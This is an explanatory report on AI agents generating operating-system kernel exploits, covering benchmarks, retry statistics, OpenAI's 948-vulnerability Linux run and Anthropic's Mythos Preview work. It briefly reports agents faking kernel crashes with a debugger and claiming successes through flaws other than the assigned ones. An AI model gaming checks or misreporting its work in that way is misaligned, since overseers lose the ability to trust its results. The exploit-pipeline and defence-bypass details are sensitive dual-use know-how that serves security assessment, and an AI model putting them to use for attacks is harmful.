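Each result in the table comes from one attempt per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises this common practice because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. An alternative is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k independent attempts. Pass@k better reflects the risk of an attack, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success.

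If an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, it fails once with probability 1 − p. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the whole benchmark five more times with a proof of concept. On Linux it solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of the 25 tasks, an average of 40.8%. If all the tasks were equally hard, five attempts should solve

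1 − (1 − 0.408)^5 ≈ 93%

of them, or about 23 tasks. GPT-5.4 actually solved 21 at least once, which is 84%.

The difference was much larger on Windows. GPT-5.4 solved 5, 6, 5, 3 and 5 of the 20 tasks, an average of 24%. The formula predicts

1 − (1 − 0.24)^5 ≈ 75%

or 15 tasks. It solved seven, which is 35%.

The prediction fails because the tasks aren't equally hard. Suppose a test has two tasks, and an agent solves one of them 80% of the time and the other never. Its average is 40%, so the formula predicts 92% after five attempts. But the agent will almost certainly solve the first task and still fail the second, for a score of 50%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out the correct method, which is to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. With more than one attempt, unequal difficulty always makes the true figure lower than the simple prediction.

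The Windows results closely resemble the two-task example. All 24 of GPT-5.4's successes came from seven tasks, which it solved in 69% of attempts. It failed all 65 attempts at the other 13 tasks. On Linux, it solved 21 tasks about half the time and failed all 20 attempts at the remaining four.

Some of those tasks may be out of reach for GPT-5.4 however often it tries, but five failures on a task don't prove that it is one of them. An agent with a 10% chance of success would fail five times in a row 59% of the time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when a benchmark contains many tasks with very small chances of success, extra attempts keep solving new ones, but more and more slowly. A maintainer should therefore not rely on one failed run to judge whether a flaw is exploitable, and even five failures leave a good deal of doubt.

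A single run can also overstate a model's ability. GPT-5.4 originally scored 7 of 20 (35%) on Windows, higher than in any of the five later runs. Those runs used a revised prompt with extra instructions, so the comparison isn't exact.

Trying a different model can work better than repeating the same one. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview alone exploited 157 flaws. Adding GPT-5.5's successes raised the total to 186, as the two models had only 91 in common.

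### Recreating kernel flaws from their patches

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier step, which is whether an agent can produce a proof of concept from the patch alone. Attackers would want this because the fix for a Linux flaw is public as soon as it enters the main kernel, but often takes weeks to reach the versions people run.

The researchers used 100 N-days from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays people who demonstrate exploits for the Linux kernel, so every flaw was known to be exploitable. The agent received the patch and a vulnerable kernel, and had up to ten hours and no internet access. A run succeeded if the agent's program crashed the kernel. The kernel included a detector that stops it as soon as certain memory errors occur, so crashes were easier to produce than on an ordinary machine.

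GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at its highest reasoning setting, reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws. The average attempt, including failures, took 19 minutes and cost about $4. GPT-5.1 Codex with medium reasoning reproduced 47. The researchers found four cases in which an agent had used the debugger to fake a crash, which they counted as failures.

Retries followed the same pattern as in KEX-bench. A second run of the stronger model reproduced 52 flaws. If all the flaws were equally hard, the two runs together should have covered about 79, but they covered 63. A third attempt at the remaining flaws brought the total to 64, and further attempts added none.

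Both models did much worse without the short message that developers normally attach to a patch to explain what it does. The stronger model's successes fell from 56 to 39 and the weaker model's from 47 to 36. Taking away the debugger had little effect, with the stronger model losing one success and the weaker model none. The stronger model reproduced 29% of the flaws that depend on precise timing, compared with 64% of the others.

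These are crash rates, and they are far too high to use as estimates of how often the models could take control of a machine. On KEX-bench, for example, GPT-5.4 turned only five of its 17 Linux faults into a primitive. But crashing the kernel is the first phase of an exploit, and an agent can now often complete that phase from public information for a few dollars.

### Larger budgets

Testers can spend more money on a test by allowing more attempts or longer ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures budgets in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of its tasks. Even at the higher limit, the average run cost around $10. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to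 the success rate, so large gains soon become expensive.

Newer models make better use of extra tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 security challenges with up to 50 million tokens per challenge, and all ten were still improving at the limit. The newer models solved more of the hard challenges, and did so more consistently. A small fixed token budget can therefore hide progress between model generations.

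Low token limits reduce scores most on the longest tasks. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Writing a kernel exploit is also a long task, so scores from short runs are best treated as minimums.

### Memorised exploits

Most tests use published flaws, and many of those flaws have published exploits that may be in a model's training data. If so, a high score could come from reproducing a known exploit, and the model could do worse on a new flaw.

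Security contests offer some evidence that prior knowledge raises scores. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a study called CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of challenges from an old, widely used collection but 6.3% of challenges in live competitions. Harder live challenges may explain part of the gap. In the same study, web search raised an agent's score from about 13% to 24%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions.

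The kernel evidence suggests a smaller effect. Pu and colleagues compared flaws patched before the models' training data ended with flaws patched afterwards. The stronger model reproduced 59% of the older flaws and 52% of the newer ones, and the weaker model reproduced 48% and 45%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with only 100 flaws the study could have missed a real advantage of 20 percentage points. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of broader attacks on computer systems, found no consistent advantage on older flaws either. However, its tasks supply information about the flaw, so a model has less to gain from remembering it.

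KEX-bench can't establish how much prior knowledge affects the scores. Only three of its 40 flaws became public after any tested model's training cutoff, which KEX-bench considers too few for a meaningful comparison. The benchmark's random addresses and values stop an agent from copying a finished answer, but a model could still remember how somebody else exploited the flaw.

Models can also remember general methods, as human experts do. Lee and Brumley saw agents reuse familiar techniques on V8 and adapt them to the specific flaw. Such reuse is much less of a problem for a test than copying. In one *ExploitGym* task, GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw that was reported after its training data ended, but only with the defences off. GPT-6 Astra later recalled a different V8 flaw, which shows that copying does happen. New flaws give the cleanest test, and OpenAI used zero-days in its October run on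 the Linux kernel.

### What ordinary users could obtain

A benchmark score may describe a model that the public can't use, or can't use in the same way. GPT-5.5's 120 successes in *ExploitGym* came with the safety filters off. OpenAI's normal filters blocked every attempt, so an ordinary customer making the same requests in May 2026 would have had no successes. The 120 is the right number for judging what the model can do and what would happen if the filters failed.

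Access to the model was another limit. When Lee and Brumley ran their V8 test in May, only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. The eight publicly available models fully exploited just one flaw between them.

An open-weight model's measured capability is close to what the public can obtain, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. Given a proof of concept, the two open-weight models in KEX-bench solved few tasks: Kimi K2.5 solved two of the 25 on Linux, Google's Gemma 4 31B solved one, and neither solved any on Windows.

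Newer models have overtaken all the leading ones tested in KEX-bench and Patch-to-PoC. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on *ExploitGym*'s kernel flaws, and GPT-6 Astra has since passed both on the benchmark as a whole. So KEX-bench's finding that Opus 4.6 solved only one Windows task without a proof of concept is poor evidence of what the best models can do now. Public releases have also caught up quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which got a perfect score on ExploitBench, came out only four months after Lee and Brumley's test.

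## Exploits for the current Linux kernel

Most kernel benchmarks use old versions of Linux, with flaws that maintainers have already fixed. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's security team set its agents the harder task of finding flaws in the latest Linux kernel and exploiting them on a stock desktop system with its standard protections on. The agents wrote working root exploits for 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The run would have cost a customer about $1.2 million in API credits.

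OpenAI published the results on 4 November in the post *A thousand fewer paths to root*. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI unveiled a day later. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security research and that only vetted customers can use.

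### From 40 million lines of code to 948 vulnerabilities

OpenAI's system has five stages, which The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) sets out. Agents look for flaws, reproduce them, assess what an attacker could do with them and write patches. Human researchers then review the results. The numbers shrink along the way:

| Step | What was left |
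|---|---|
| Choosing code to audit | About 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel |
| Looking for flaws | 2,308 candidates |
| Reproducing them | 1,724 vulnerabilities |
| Judging what an attacker could gain | 1,238 that could give root, 313 that could leak information |
| Writing exploits | 1,169 root exploits, 291 proofs of concept for leaks |
| Merging root exploits that share a flaw | 948 distinct vulnerabilities |

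The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, but an ordinary user can't reach most of the parts worth attacking. One group of agents therefore picked out security-relevant code that low-privileged users can reach and divided it into 5,034 targets, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 扫描 Linux 内核发现 948 个可提权漏洞* (2026). A second group read that code and produced the 2,308 candidates within 12 hours.

Other agents then spent 30 hours trying to trigger each candidate in an isolated virtual machine, and succeeded with about three quarters of them. The "30-hour run" in some headlines refers only to this step. When Heelan tested o3 on kernel code in May 2025, it produced about one real finding for every fifty false ones.

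Some of the other 584 candidates may be real flaws that the agents failed to reproduce, so Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* is probably too harsh in describing them as false positives. IT之家 reports that most of them needed special permissions, difficult timing or particular conditions to trigger. Only 3.1% were errors of analysis, where the model had assumed something that could never happen.

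The agents that wrote exploits faced KASLR and several other common defences. SMEP and SMAP use the processor to stop the kernel from running code or touching data in an ordinary program's memory, where an attacker could otherwise place code or data for the kernel to use. Hardened usercopy checks the size of the data that the kernel copies to and from programs. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not weakened the desktop system for the test.

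In its summary, OpenAI called the system "a commonly used Linux distribution" but did not name it. The name would be useful because an exploit that works on one distribution may fail on another.

The last step removed duplicates, because two agents can report what look like separate flaws but have exploited the same faulty code. Hardwareluxx reports that OpenAI grouped the 1,169 exploits by the patches that fixed them, which left 948.

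### Why 948 out of 1,724 is not a success rate

The 1,724 is a count from before OpenAI merged the duplicates and the 948 is from afterwards, so dividing 948 by 1,724, which gives 55%, doesn't give the share of flaws that the agents managed to exploit. If agents reproduced ten flaws and exploited all ten, but two turned out to be duplicates, the same division would give 80% even though the agents succeeded every time.

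The 1,724 also include flaws that could never have given anyone root, some of which only leak information. If the two groups in the table don't overlap, another 173 flaws offered neither root nor a leak.

It is fairer to compare the 1,169 root exploits with the 1,238 flaws that the system had judged capable of giving root, which gives a success rate of 94%. This rate still somewhat overstates the agents' ability, because it leaves out any flaws that the system wrongly dismissed.

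This helps explain why the rate is so much higher than the 11% that GPT-5.5 achieved on the kernel flaws in *ExploitGym*. *ExploitGym* assigned the flaws, many of which may not be exploitable, whereas OpenAI's agents could choose ones that looked promising. OpenAI also used a stronger model and spent $775,900 on the exploit-writing stage. That is about $450 per reproduced flaw, compared with an average of $35 per *ExploitGym* task for GPT-5.5.

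The figure of 948 is also not an estimate of how many such flaws the kernel contains, because the agents read 7% of the code, and a better model or a second run might find more in that 7%.

### How OpenAI checked the exploits

It is easy to confirm that an exploit gained root access, but harder to confirm which flaw it used. OpenAI found that 20 of 200 claimed successes in the early run had used a zero-day other than the assigned flaw. A maintainer who patched only the assigned flaw in one of those cases would have left the one the exploit used open.

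Mistakes of this kind could also inflate the total. If ten agents with different assignments all reached root through the same easy flaw, a careless count would record ten dangerous vulnerabilities instead of one. Help Net Security reports that after that run, OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added its independent check. The error rate in October should therefore be well below the early run's 10%, though OpenAI's figures don't include a new rate.

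Patches are another possible source of error in the count. The model's first patches stopped the proof of concept, but some missed variants of the same flaw, according to IT之家. A patch that is too narrow can make one flaw look like two, because a variant of the exploit still works. Other patches were bloated, ignored the project's coding style or might have slowed the kernel down. OpenAI improved the patches by adding constraints and going through several rounds, and some of them exposed problems in earlier fixes by human experts. The count of 948 may still include duplicates, but if as many as a tenth of the cases were duplicates, more than 850 would remain.

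A person also reviews each exploit, patch and severity rating before OpenAI reports the flaw. The company had sent hundreds of reports by early November, so some of the 948 may still have been waiting for that final review.

OpenAI's researchers also studied a sample of 166 exploits and found ten techniques they had never seen before. They showed these to outside experts in kernel exploitation, who didn't recognise them either. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons.

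This differs from the earlier evidence, in which models got past defences mostly by using gaps that human exploit writers had already published. Judging a defence secure only because nobody knows a way around it now looks less reliable. However, exploit writers who sell their work keep their methods secret, so a technique that is new to a few experts may already be in use elsewhere. It is also unclear which model was responsible. An earlier OpenAI run, in July, produced exactly 166 exploits, so the sample may have been that set.

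### What each exploit cost

The July run used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older general-purpose model. OpenAI also tried its system on an adapted version of the kernel used in kernelCTF, Google's programme that pays for Linux exploits. That kernel is harder to attack because Google has added defences and removed features that an attacker could otherwise reach. The table gives each run's API cost per distinct root exploit.

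| Run | Target | Root exploits | API cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | Linux kernel | 166 | $513,700 | about $3,090 |
| October 2026, GPT-6 Cyber | Latest kernel, stock desktop system | 948 | $1,213,430 | about $1,280 |
| kernelCTF test | Adapted hardened kernel | 21 | $32,936 | about $1,570 |

Between July and October, the number of exploits rose almost sixfold, while the cost of each one fell by nearly 60%. The kernel should have been a harder target by October, since maintainers had spent three more months fixing flaws. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI reported 24 root exploits from GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. Without a matching budget, that number can't be compared directly with the others.

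The better model is probably only part of the explanation, because OpenAI also spent more than twice as much in October and may have improved the rest of the system. But some separate evidence suggests that newer models rely less on human expertise built into the system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber worked within a complex system of agents that included a layer of technical guidance on kernel exploitation. IT之家 reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber did better without that layer than GPT-5.5 Cyber had done with it.

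Each kernelCTF exploit cost only about a fifth more than one on the ordinary desktop, a far smaller increase than the extra hardening might suggest. The run was small, at less than 3% of October's cost, and produced 21 root exploits and 25 proofs of concept for information leaks in 112 hours. With fewer features to attack, there are presumably fewer flaws to find, and the price would rise as the easy ones ran out. The test therefore shows the price of only the first 21 exploits and gives little idea of how many more there are.

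Google's programme had accepted 26 zero-day root exploits from outside researchers in 2026 by the time OpenAI published its results. OpenAI's system came close to that number in less than five days.

All these costs cover only the use of the model. OpenAI also had to pay the people who built the system and who spent days analysing its results, and to pay for trial runs, including the one in which agents used the wrong flaws. Kernel maintainers, many of whom don't work for OpenAI or anyone connected with it, then have to read the reports and test the patches.

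In other ways the figures may be too high as a guide to an attacker's costs. They include the cost of writing patches, which an attacker wouldn't need, although this was a fairly small part of the total. Finding candidates cost $316,500, writing exploits cost $775,900, and reproducing and patching the flaws together cost only about $121,000. Infobae reports that OpenAI also regards its costs as a ceiling, because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper.

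An attacker usually needs one exploit, not 948. About half of the candidates in October led to a root exploit, so someone with the same model and a working system would probably not have to search for long. Including setup, the first exploit would cost more than $1,280 but far less than $1.2 million.

OpenAI compared its costs with what contests pay. Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a Linux root exploit, and another contest, TyphoonPWN, has paid $70,000. At those prices, 948 exploits would be worth about $19 million to $66 million, or 16 to 55 times what the run cost.

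Nobody would pay that much, because contests offer high prices for exploits that are scarce, and an organiser who received 948 at once would have no reason to pay the full price for each. Hundreds of the flaws were also already public or under repair by the time OpenAI finished its analysis. The estimate for the kernelCTF exploits has a similar problem, because Google had not yet accepted them. If Google accepted all 21, they would earn about $1.5 million, or about 45 times the API cost. OpenAI concluded on this basis that its system "was net profitable at the time of this research".

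Rewards may not survive large numbers of automated entries. In October, Google suspended part of its reward programme for open-source software because it received so many invalid automated reports, according to Clubic's *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux*. The bounty figures are best read as a measure of how much skilled human labour these exploits used to require.

### Flaws that others were already finding

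OpenAI's scan and manual analysis took ten days. By the end, maintainers had already fixed 61 of the 948 vulnerabilities in the main version of the kernel. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and developers were publicly reporting and discussing 299 more. These 403 vulnerabilities made up 43% of the total.

Much of this happened without OpenAI's help, since Infobae reports that the maintainers had made progress on their own. Other people, probably using AI tools, were finding the same flaws at about the same time. This supports OpenAI's results, because hundreds of the flaws drew attention from people with no stake in its announcement. But it also suggests that unreported flaws may not stay secret. If defenders found two fifths of the set independently, a capable attacker could have found many of them too.

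The 403 also affects how many of the exploits should count as zero-days. International Business Times reports that 588 of the 948 vulnerabilities were previously unknown, but subtracting 403 from 948 leaves 545. The difference of 43 matches the number with patches in preparation. OpenAI may have counted those 43 as unknown, or they may also be among the 299 under public discussion and so have been counted twice, which would make the true total 360 instead of 403. Either way, more than half of the vulnerabilities appear to have been new.

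Public discussion of the 299 flaws may have made them more dangerous for a while, because anyone following it could learn where the problem was before a fix existed. Even the 61 fixes had reached only the main kernel. A distribution still has to include a fix in its own version and users have to install it, which often takes weeks.

Attackers had no public description of the remaining 545 or 588 flaws to work from, but users had no fix on the way unless OpenAI reported them. The company started with the most serious cases, as the Linux community had suggested, and had disclosed 304 critical findings with proposed patches by the time it launched GPT-6 Cyber.

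### What Mythos Preview had done by April

Six months before OpenAI's run, Anthropic had shown that a model could write Linux root exploits on its own, though on a much smaller scale. Its researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory flaws reported in the kernel in 2024 and 2025 and asked it to choose the ones that looked exploitable. It chose 40, then tried to write a root exploit for each, with no human help after the first instruction. More than half the attempts succeeded.

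The model therefore exploited at least 21 of the original 100 flaws, compared with 12 of 193 kernel flaws in *ExploitGym*. Anthropic's conditions were more generous. The model could pick its own targets and combine the assigned flaw with others, while *ExploitGym* had a two-hour limit and a judge that rejected exploits of the wrong flaw.

Carlini and colleagues checked these successes by running each exploit to see whether it gave them root, and they spent several days verifying the two they published. Both of those exploited flaws that had been fixed more than a year earlier. Even before the fixes, they would have failed on many real systems, because they needed a network-administration permission that most well-protected machines don't give ordinary users. The model's training data may also have included discussions of the flaws, but the researchers doubted that this mattered, because the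 model had written equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

The exploits for previously unknown flaws are the better comparison with OpenAI's run. Mythos Preview found new vulnerabilities in the kernel and wrote several root exploits for them, with all the defences on. A single vulnerability was often not enough, and Anthropic had nearly a dozen examples in which the model combined two, three or sometimes four into one working exploit.

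Combining flaws requires a kind of planning that simpler tests don't measure. The model has to identify two limited capabilities that are of little use alone but would together give it control. The possibility of combining flaws also affects how maintainers should rank their work, since a minor leak can become serious when somebody finds another flaw to combine it with. The 291 information leaks from OpenAI's run therefore look more important than they would if listed separately as lesser flaws.

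In April, maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws behind these exploits, so Anthropic couldn't publish the details. For some of the unpublished flaws and exploits, it instead published cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that would no longer match if anyone changed the underlying documents. Outsiders can use them later to confirm that Anthropic had those documents in April. The fingerprints don't record how many attempts failed, so there is no success rate for the new flaws to compare with OpenAI's 94%.

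By then, people outside the AI companies were also using models for this work, usually as assistants. Lee Jia Jie, a researcher at the security company Star Labs, used AI to help find a kernel flaw and to write the exploit faster. The exploit gave root access on CentOS Stream 9, a Linux distribution related to Red Hat's. Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* presents this as AI speeding up an expert's work, whereas in the OpenAI and Anthropic runs the agents did the technical work and people checked it.

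### Attacks over a network

Every exploit in OpenAI's total requires the attacker to already have access to the target machine. An exploit that took control of the Linux kernel over a network would be far more dangerous.

Models have been finding kernel flaws that might be exploitable since at least 2025, when Heelan's o3 experiment found one in the kernel's file-sharing code. In 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told a security conference that Claude Code had helped him find several memory flaws in the kernel, one of them 23 years old, that he described as remotely exploitable. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he said, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026).

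Mythos Preview identified many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it failed to turn any of them into a working exploit, even after several thousand scans of the code. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. These are much more likely to stop a remote attacker, who can only send network traffic, than a local one, who can run programs on the machine, learn from the results and use one flaw to discover what is needed to exploit another. The same model did write a remote root exploit for FreeBSD, whose kernel lacks some of those layers.

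Mythos Preview's failure was eight months ago, and models have improved a great deal since. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks over a network. But the targets the article names are server applications such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, which run on top of an operating system. An attacker who breaks into one of them can gain an ordinary account on the machine, and could then use a local kernel exploit to take full control. Together, the two steps would have much the same effect as a remote kernel exploit, at least on machines that run a vulnerable application.

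OpenAI's October run can't show whether newer models would succeed where Mythos Preview failed. Its agents looked only at code that a low-privileged user of the machine could reach, and they aimed for local exploits. The 948 include no remote exploits because OpenAI didn't ask for them. Mythos Preview's failure in April doesn't establish a lasting limit on AI models.

### How kernel maintainers have responded

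Flaws are reaching the kernel's maintainers much faster than before. At the Kernel Recipes 2026 conference, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, showed a chart of the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release. The number stayed at around 500 for several years, then rose to nearly 2,000 (TechSpot, 2026). Most of these are probably much less serious than OpenAI's 948, because a flaw can enter the catalogue even if no one has shown how to exploit it. Maintainers still need time to assess and repair them.

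OpenAI is one of many sources of this work. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in large open-source projects, including Linux. Maintainers have complained that many AI-assisted reports are vague or unreliable. A working exploit removes most of the doubt about whether a flaw is real and whether it matters.

Proposed patches also help if they are good enough, though maintainers still have to decide whether to accept the ones OpenAI sends. The company is sending its remaining reports gradually, with the help of partners in a programme it started in June with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers have more reports to deal with but no more time or money, and promises that security engineers will review findings before passing them on. This review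 keeps poor reports away from maintainers, but it also delays fixes for some serious flaws.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees its releases, sounded fairly hopeful in his weekly update on 8 November. He mentioned "various AI fixes" in the new version and said fixes now seemed to be arriving faster than new reports, adding "that sounds lovely if true". He wasn't responding to OpenAI's announcement from a few days earlier.

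## Exploits for Windows, Apple, Android and BSD systems

For operating systems other than Linux, the evidence consists mostly of individual exploits rather than large test runs. Many come from Calif, a small security company that studies what AI can do for attackers. Calif sells security services, so its announcements are partly advertising, but software makers have confirmed several of its findings.

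Outsiders can check some of these exploits much more thoroughly than others. Calif published its full exploit for FreeBSD, but by early November it had released only videos of its iPhone work. In several cases, Calif hasn't said how much of the work AI did.

### FreeBSD

On 26 March 2026, FreeBSD fixed CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw in the part of its kernel that shares files over a network. FreeBSD credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" with finding it. The security vendor Penligent notes that the flaw affected every supported version of FreeBSD. An attacker could use the flaw to take full control of a file server from another machine.

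Three days later, Calif asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for a FreeBSD 14.4 system that lacked the new fix. According to *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)* (Ryan A., 2026), the job took about eight hours, and Claude was working for about four of them. Claude wrote two exploits that used different strategies, and both gave the attacker a root command line on the target on the first try.

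Calif also published all 44 of its prompts, which show what the human contributed. Some were routine, such as requests for a clearer write-up, but others supplied expertise. The operator pointed out that FreeBSD did not randomise the kernel's location, told Claude to work in stages and referred it to another remote exploit as an example. The operator also rejected ideas that would work only for someone who already had access to the machine. Without those corrections, Claude might have produced a working exploit that proved much less.

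Anthropic's account describes no such help. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found the flaw after several hours of scanning hundreds of kernel files, then exploited it without further guidance. Carlini told flyingpenguin by email (*FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, 2026) that he had written the software that directed the model's search, adapted it from Linux to FreeBSD, and then pointed the model at a similar system for writing exploits. So Mythos Preview worked alone, but within a system that an expert had built and aimed at FreeBSD.

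Calif's exploit needed a valid login ticket for the file server, though any ordinary user's ticket would do. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview found a way in for an attacker with no account, which would make the flaw considerably more dangerous.

Critics objected that the target was too easy. FreeBSD 14 has no KASLR, and the vulnerable code had no stack canary. One reader of Calif's blog compared the result to the exploits people wrote in the 1990s. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that the flaw was unusually exploitable because none of the usual mitigations applied to that part of the code. They also say the exploits they were free to discuss were the simplest they had.

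The blog flyingpenguin goes further and argues that the ability was already commonplace. It cites tests by the security company AISLE in which all eight open-weight models detected the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. But AISLE ran those tests after the flaw was public, and detecting a flaw is much easier than exploiting it. One of the eight, Qwen3 32B, rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and then concluded that there was no way to exploit it.

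The blog's better argument is that Opus 4.6, an older model, also produced a working exploit. Opus 4.6 had an expert correcting it, so the main difference between the two cases is autonomy. The blog also asserts that Mythos Preview merely recalled a 2007 fix to related code, but it doesn't show this.

Opus 4.6 had more success on FreeBSD than its near-zero score in Anthropic's tests suggests. Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (2026) describes an audit from March in which more than 25 agents read parts of the kernel and Opus 4.6 checked their reports. The audit produced 39 confirmed findings. For three of them, AI wrote working exploits that gave root access over a network without a login, and Calif verified the exploits. One of the three may have been the example the operator showed Claude during the work on CVE-2026-4747.

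Opus 4.6, with human steering, helped produce remote root exploits for at least four FreeBSD flaws. FreeBSD's developers decided to document the danger of the three audit findings instead of fixing them.

### OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a related system with a reputation for security, and people often use it for firewalls and other network equipment. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections.

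This flaw lets an attacker crash the machine but doesn't give them control of it. It makes the kernel try to write to an address where there is no usable memory. The kernel can't safely continue, so the machine stops. To take control, an attacker would need the write to land somewhere useful, such as the record of what each user may do, and this flaw doesn't let them choose the address.

An attacker could repeat a crash as often as they liked and keep a company's network offline, but a crash counts here as a proof of concept, not a working exploit.

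Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. The most serious of its several dozen findings was a crash, so the search apparently found no way to take control of the system. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

On 16 October, Calif announced a root exploit for a 37-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's kernel, but didn't specify in the announcement what part AI played.

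### How a model attacks software without its source code

Anyone can read the source code of FreeBSD and OpenBSD, but Microsoft and Apple keep much of theirs private and distribute compiled programs. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and discards most of what makes it readable, including comments and usually the names of variables and functions. Recovering the program's logic from those instructions is called reverse engineering, and it used to take experts a lot of time.

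Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search compiled programs for flaws in two steps. The model first reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program. Agents then searched the reconstruction for flaws and checked the ones they suspected against the original program, because a reconstruction can contain mistakes. The team repeated the search many times, working offline and within the rules of each company's bug-bounty programme.

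Anthropic says that this method produced remote attacks that crash servers, firmware exploits that give root access to smartphones, and exploits that give an ordinary user full control of desktop operating systems. It also says that Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system, and that the exploits it discusses worked with all defences on. For the closed systems, however, Anthropic named no product or version and gave no success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the targets were current or how it confirmed each success.

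### Anthropic's hashes

The hashes (cryptographic fingerprints) that Anthropic published for its Linux exploits are from a list of 15 that also covers some of its work on other systems. A hash proves very little until Anthropic releases the matching document, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could even be empty.

Only two of the 15 hashes relate to closed systems, one for a smartphone lock-screen bypass and the other for a remote crash of an operating system. The six hashes for local privilege escalation are all for FreeBSD and Linux. Anthropic would therefore need to publish more than the listed documents to provide public evidence for its claim to have taken full control of closed desktop systems.

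Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected company or project. For flaws reported by 7 April, when the hashes appeared, that period ended by 20 August. On 17 July, the hashes still had no links, and it isn't clear how many documents Anthropic has revealed since. A document that is still missing may not be overdue, because human reviewers check the most serious findings before Anthropic reports them, which can delay the start of the 135 days.

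The FreeBSD flaw gives some reason to take the unpublished claims seriously, since FreeBSD confirmed it and Calif exploited it independently. But exploiting it meant getting past so few defences that it is weak evidence about Windows or macOS.

### Windows and the hacking contests

Of the major desktop systems, Windows has the least public evidence. On 22 July, Calif published an exploit for CVE-2026-50343, a flaw in the Windows Install Service. The exploit gives an ordinary user the privileges of SYSTEM, an account roughly as powerful as root on Linux. Calif describes it as completely reliable. It uses a logic flaw, a faulty rule in the program, and doesn't need to corrupt memory, so defences such as randomised memory layout don't help. In the announcement, Calif credits a researcher called r0keb but doesn't say what AI contributed.

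KEX-bench provides clearer evidence of what models can do on Windows, but it stopped at a kernel primitive on old versions.

Hacking contests could fill this gap, because their rules require current targets and an independent check. After the Pwn2Own contest in May, a Trend Micro researcher asked some contestants how they had used AI. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that all of them had used language models at some stage. Many used a coding agent to look for flaws and got a high rate of false alarms. Some used AI mainly to develop exploits, particularly to hide an attack from security software. None reported having access to Mythos Preview.

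These interviews covered attacks on AI products, such as coding tools, so they don't show that AI built any of the contest's Windows or macOS exploits. They do suggest that by May, expert exploit writers saw language models as ordinary tools.

### macOS

The best-documented exploit for a closed desktop system is the one Calif built for macOS in spring 2026. It had to get past Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), a defence that Apple built into its newest processors. MIE tags blocks of memory, and a program can use a block only through a pointer with the matching tag. The tag changes when a block is reused, so a pointer left over from an earlier use will usually fail, as will a pointer meant for a neighbouring block.

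Calif reports that Apple spent five years on Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) and found that it disrupted every publicly known exploit chain against modern iOS. Calif researcher Bruce Dang found two flaws in macOS on 25 April. Two colleagues joined him, and by 1 May they had an exploit that gave an ordinary user root access on macOS 26.4.1. It worked on a physical M5 computer with MIE enabled.

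Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit. It found the flaws quickly because they belonged to familiar types. Getting past MIE was harder because the defence was so new, and Calif says human experts contributed at this step. A good model and several experts did this work together in a week, so the result doesn't show that the model could have done it alone.

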